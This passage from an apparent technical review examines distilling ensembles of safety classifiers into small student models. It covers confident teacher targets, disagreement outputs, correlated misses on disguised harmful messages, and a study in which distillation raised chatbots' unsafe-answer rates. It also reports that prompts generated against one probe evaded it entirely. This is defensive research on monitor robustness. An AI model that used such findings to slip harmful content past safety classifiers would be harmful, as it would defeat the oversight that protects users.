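Confident teacher scores on these examples can harm the student, as the slope of the ordinary two-class distillation loss shows. The slope with respect to the student's logit is q − p, where q is the student's score and p is the teacher's. Suppose the student can't use the features that identify a message as harmful, so it scores the message at 0.5. If the teacher also scores it at 0.5, the slope is 0 and the message doesn't change the student. If the teacher scores it at 0.99, the slope is −0.49, and training keeps pushing the student's score up. The student can then reduce the loss only by memorising irrelevant details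 of that message.

Lee and Chung proved a version of this for a simplified two-layer network. One feature is available to both student and teacher, and another is available only to some teachers. The student always learns the shared feature. If the teacher is uncertain about examples with the other feature, the student's error on new altered inputs with the shared feature approaches 0. If the teacher is confident about them, the student memorises noise and that error stays at about 50% or more. The proof assumes a very confident teacher and limits how the inputs can change, so it explains the mechanism but doesn't predict error rates for real classifiers.

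A test with random labels supports the explanation. The researchers shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a network without a teacher. The network learned nearly all of the shuffled labels, and its robust accuracy on test images followed almost the same path as with the correct labels, so it had learned little of general use from these images with either set of labels. Shuffling the same number of labels among learnable images did serious damage.

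They also compared two teachers using five distillation methods, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. The more robust teacher, with a robust accuracy of 66.1%, had an average entropy of 0.059 on unlearnable images, so it was nearly certain. The other, with a robust accuracy of 57.7%, had an average entropy of 1.882, close to the maximum of about 2.303 for ten classes. Averaged over the five methods, students of the confident teacher reached a robust accuracy of 40.7%, and students of the uncertain one reached 50.6%.

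### Whether averaging provides the right uncertainty

An ensemble's average prediction is uncertain when its members disagree, so training on the average might protect a student from confident targets on examples it can't learn. No study appears to have tested this, so what follows is inferred from the loss and the image results.

The table uses the slope q − p for a student that scores an example at 0.5:

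| Teachers' scores | Training target | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher at 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.45 |
| Three at 0.95 and two at 0.075 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Five at 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.45 |

When the teachers disagree, as in the second row, their average puts less than a quarter as much pressure on the student as one confident teacher does. Averaging changes nothing when they agree, so the benefit depends on whether the teachers disagree about the examples that this student can't learn.

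The image results suggest that the teachers may often agree on examples that are too hard for a small student. Larger networks can learn many images that small ones can't, so several large teachers may all be confident about such an example. The Bartoldson and Gowal teachers were both confident on altered images, and their answers were usually close to the true label, so averaging the two would probably still give confident targets.

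A developer can check this before training the final student. Lee and Chung found that one small reference network was enough to identify an approximate set of unlearnable images. For text, a developer could adversarially train one small classifier, collect the training messages it misclassifies once they are rewritten, and look up the ensemble's stored scores for them. If most of those scores are close to 0 or 1, averaging isn't making the targets uncertain enough. The developer could then soften the targets for those messages or give them less weight.

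Preserving the disagreement may also undo some of the benefit of averaging. In a student with five separate heads, three heads receive a target of 0.95 and two receive 0.075, instead of the moderate target of 0.60. If every head starts at 0.5, the slopes are −0.45 for three heads and 0.425 for two. While the heads are alike, these slopes mostly cancel in the shared body, averaging −0.10. As the heads become different, the slopes no longer cancel in the same way, and the body may memorise details of the message to match each teacher.

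A student that predicts the variance has a similar problem, because it must produce the right variance for a message whose relevant features it can't detect. Preserving disagreement may therefore conflict with inheriting robustness in small students. A developer can test this by training one student with the disagreement output and one without it, then comparing their miss rates on deceptive messages at the same false-positive rate.

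### The disagreement output on unfamiliar inputs

Independently trained teachers can disagree about unfamiliar inputs without any training to do so. A student's disagreement output is a learned prediction, so on unfamiliar inputs it has to extrapolate. The following simplified example shows the difference. Suppose each teacher calculates its logit as

zₘ = w · x + cₘ · u

The vector x describes the familiar content of a message, and w holds the weights that the teachers have learned for it. The feature u is 1 if the message contains a new slang term and 0 otherwise. If no training message contains the term, u is always 0, so the gradient of the loss with respect to cₘ is 0 and training leaves cₘ at its random starting value.

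Three teachers might have starting values of 2, 0 and −1. On a message with the new term and otherwise neutral content, their scores are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.27, with a variance of 0.064. This disagreement is a sign that none of them has learned the term.

The student's disagreement output also has a weight for u, and distillation on the same kind of messages never changes it either. The weight stays at its starting value, which is unrelated to the teachers' weights for u. When the new term appears, the student's predicted disagreement may therefore rise, fall or stay the same, regardless of the teachers' outputs.

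Real classifiers are more complicated, and an ensemble's disagreement can fail here too. Teachers fine-tuned from one base model may start with the same value of c, which is one way shared training reduces diversity. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, would also bring unused values closer together.

Separate heads may keep some of the ensemble's natural divergence if they start from different random weights, because they can respond differently to features that training never used, as long as the shared body passes those features on. Hydra's heads start as copies of one head, so their unused weights are initially identical. Several small models that share no weights should preserve more of this divergence but need more compute. These are again inferences, and the image results described earlier are mixed. Distilled disagreement detected unfamiliar images well on small datasets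 but barely better than chance on a harder test.

Disguised harmful messages add another risk, because the student's verdict and its disagreement output usually depend on the same shared layers, so one disguise can make both fail. Suppose the verdict misses 10% of these messages and the disagreement output fails to escalate 10% of them. Only 1% get past both if the failures are independent, but 10% do if the failures always coincide. A robustness test should therefore count the harmful messages that the student both labels safe and fails to escalate.

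Operators can also check the disagreement output during use by running the teachers on a random sample of traffic. In the earlier computation example, sampling 1% of messages would raise the total from 1% to 2% of what the full ensemble needs. The sample doesn't depend on the student's outputs, so it can reveal topics on which the teachers disagree but the student predicts agreement. It is less useful for catching rare attempts at deception. If a service receives a million messages a day and 100 are harmful, a 1% sample contains only about one of those 100.

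### Evidence from text

In one experiment on text, distilling safe behaviour made chatbots less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They fine-tuned three smaller chat models on those answers and tested them on 3,150 other prompts. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. The table gives the same rate for the students, with the last column showing a second version trained only on simple refusals:

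| Chat model | Before training | All of the teacher's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on all the answers increased the unsafe rate of every model, although the change for Llama was not statistically significant. A language model judge classified about a third of the teacher's answers as borderline, such as careful discussions of sensitive history. Training without these answers made Llama and Qwen safer than before training, but Gemma was still less safe than before.

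Zhang and colleagues suggest that borderline answers confused the students, that distillation amplified the teacher's weaknesses, and that the students forgot some of their earlier training. The experiment with simple refusals supports the first explanation. All three models also became less accurate at mathematics, which is consistent with forgetting. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the teacher's weaknesses.

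The result applies only indirectly to safety classifiers. The students were chat models that could already refuse harmful requests, and they learned from written answers. A classifier trained on scores doesn't write answers and has no refusal behavior to lose. Forgetting is a more relevant risk if a developer starts from an existing guard model, since distillation on a narrow transfer set could weaken its knowledge of other harms or languages. Zhang and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which training on soft labels weakened safety more than training on written answers, but that work also studied models that generate text.

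Removing borderline material worked for two of the chat models, but it may not suit a classifier that has to preserve disagreement. Teachers probably disagree most on borderline messages, so removing them would take away the examples that the student needs to learn the disagreement output. A developer can keep those messages and check that the student's miss rate doesn't rise on clear cases or in languages that the transfer set lacks.

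Distilled guard models have done well on jailbreak benchmarks. The small YuFeng-XGuard model, for example, nearly matched its teacher on jailbreak prompts. But these benchmarks contain fixed prompts that nobody chose to deceive that particular student. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one probe blocked 89% of the unmodified harmful requests but none of the test prompts generated specifically for it. A student that matches its teachers on a fixed benchmark may therefore still be much less robust against prompts that target it.
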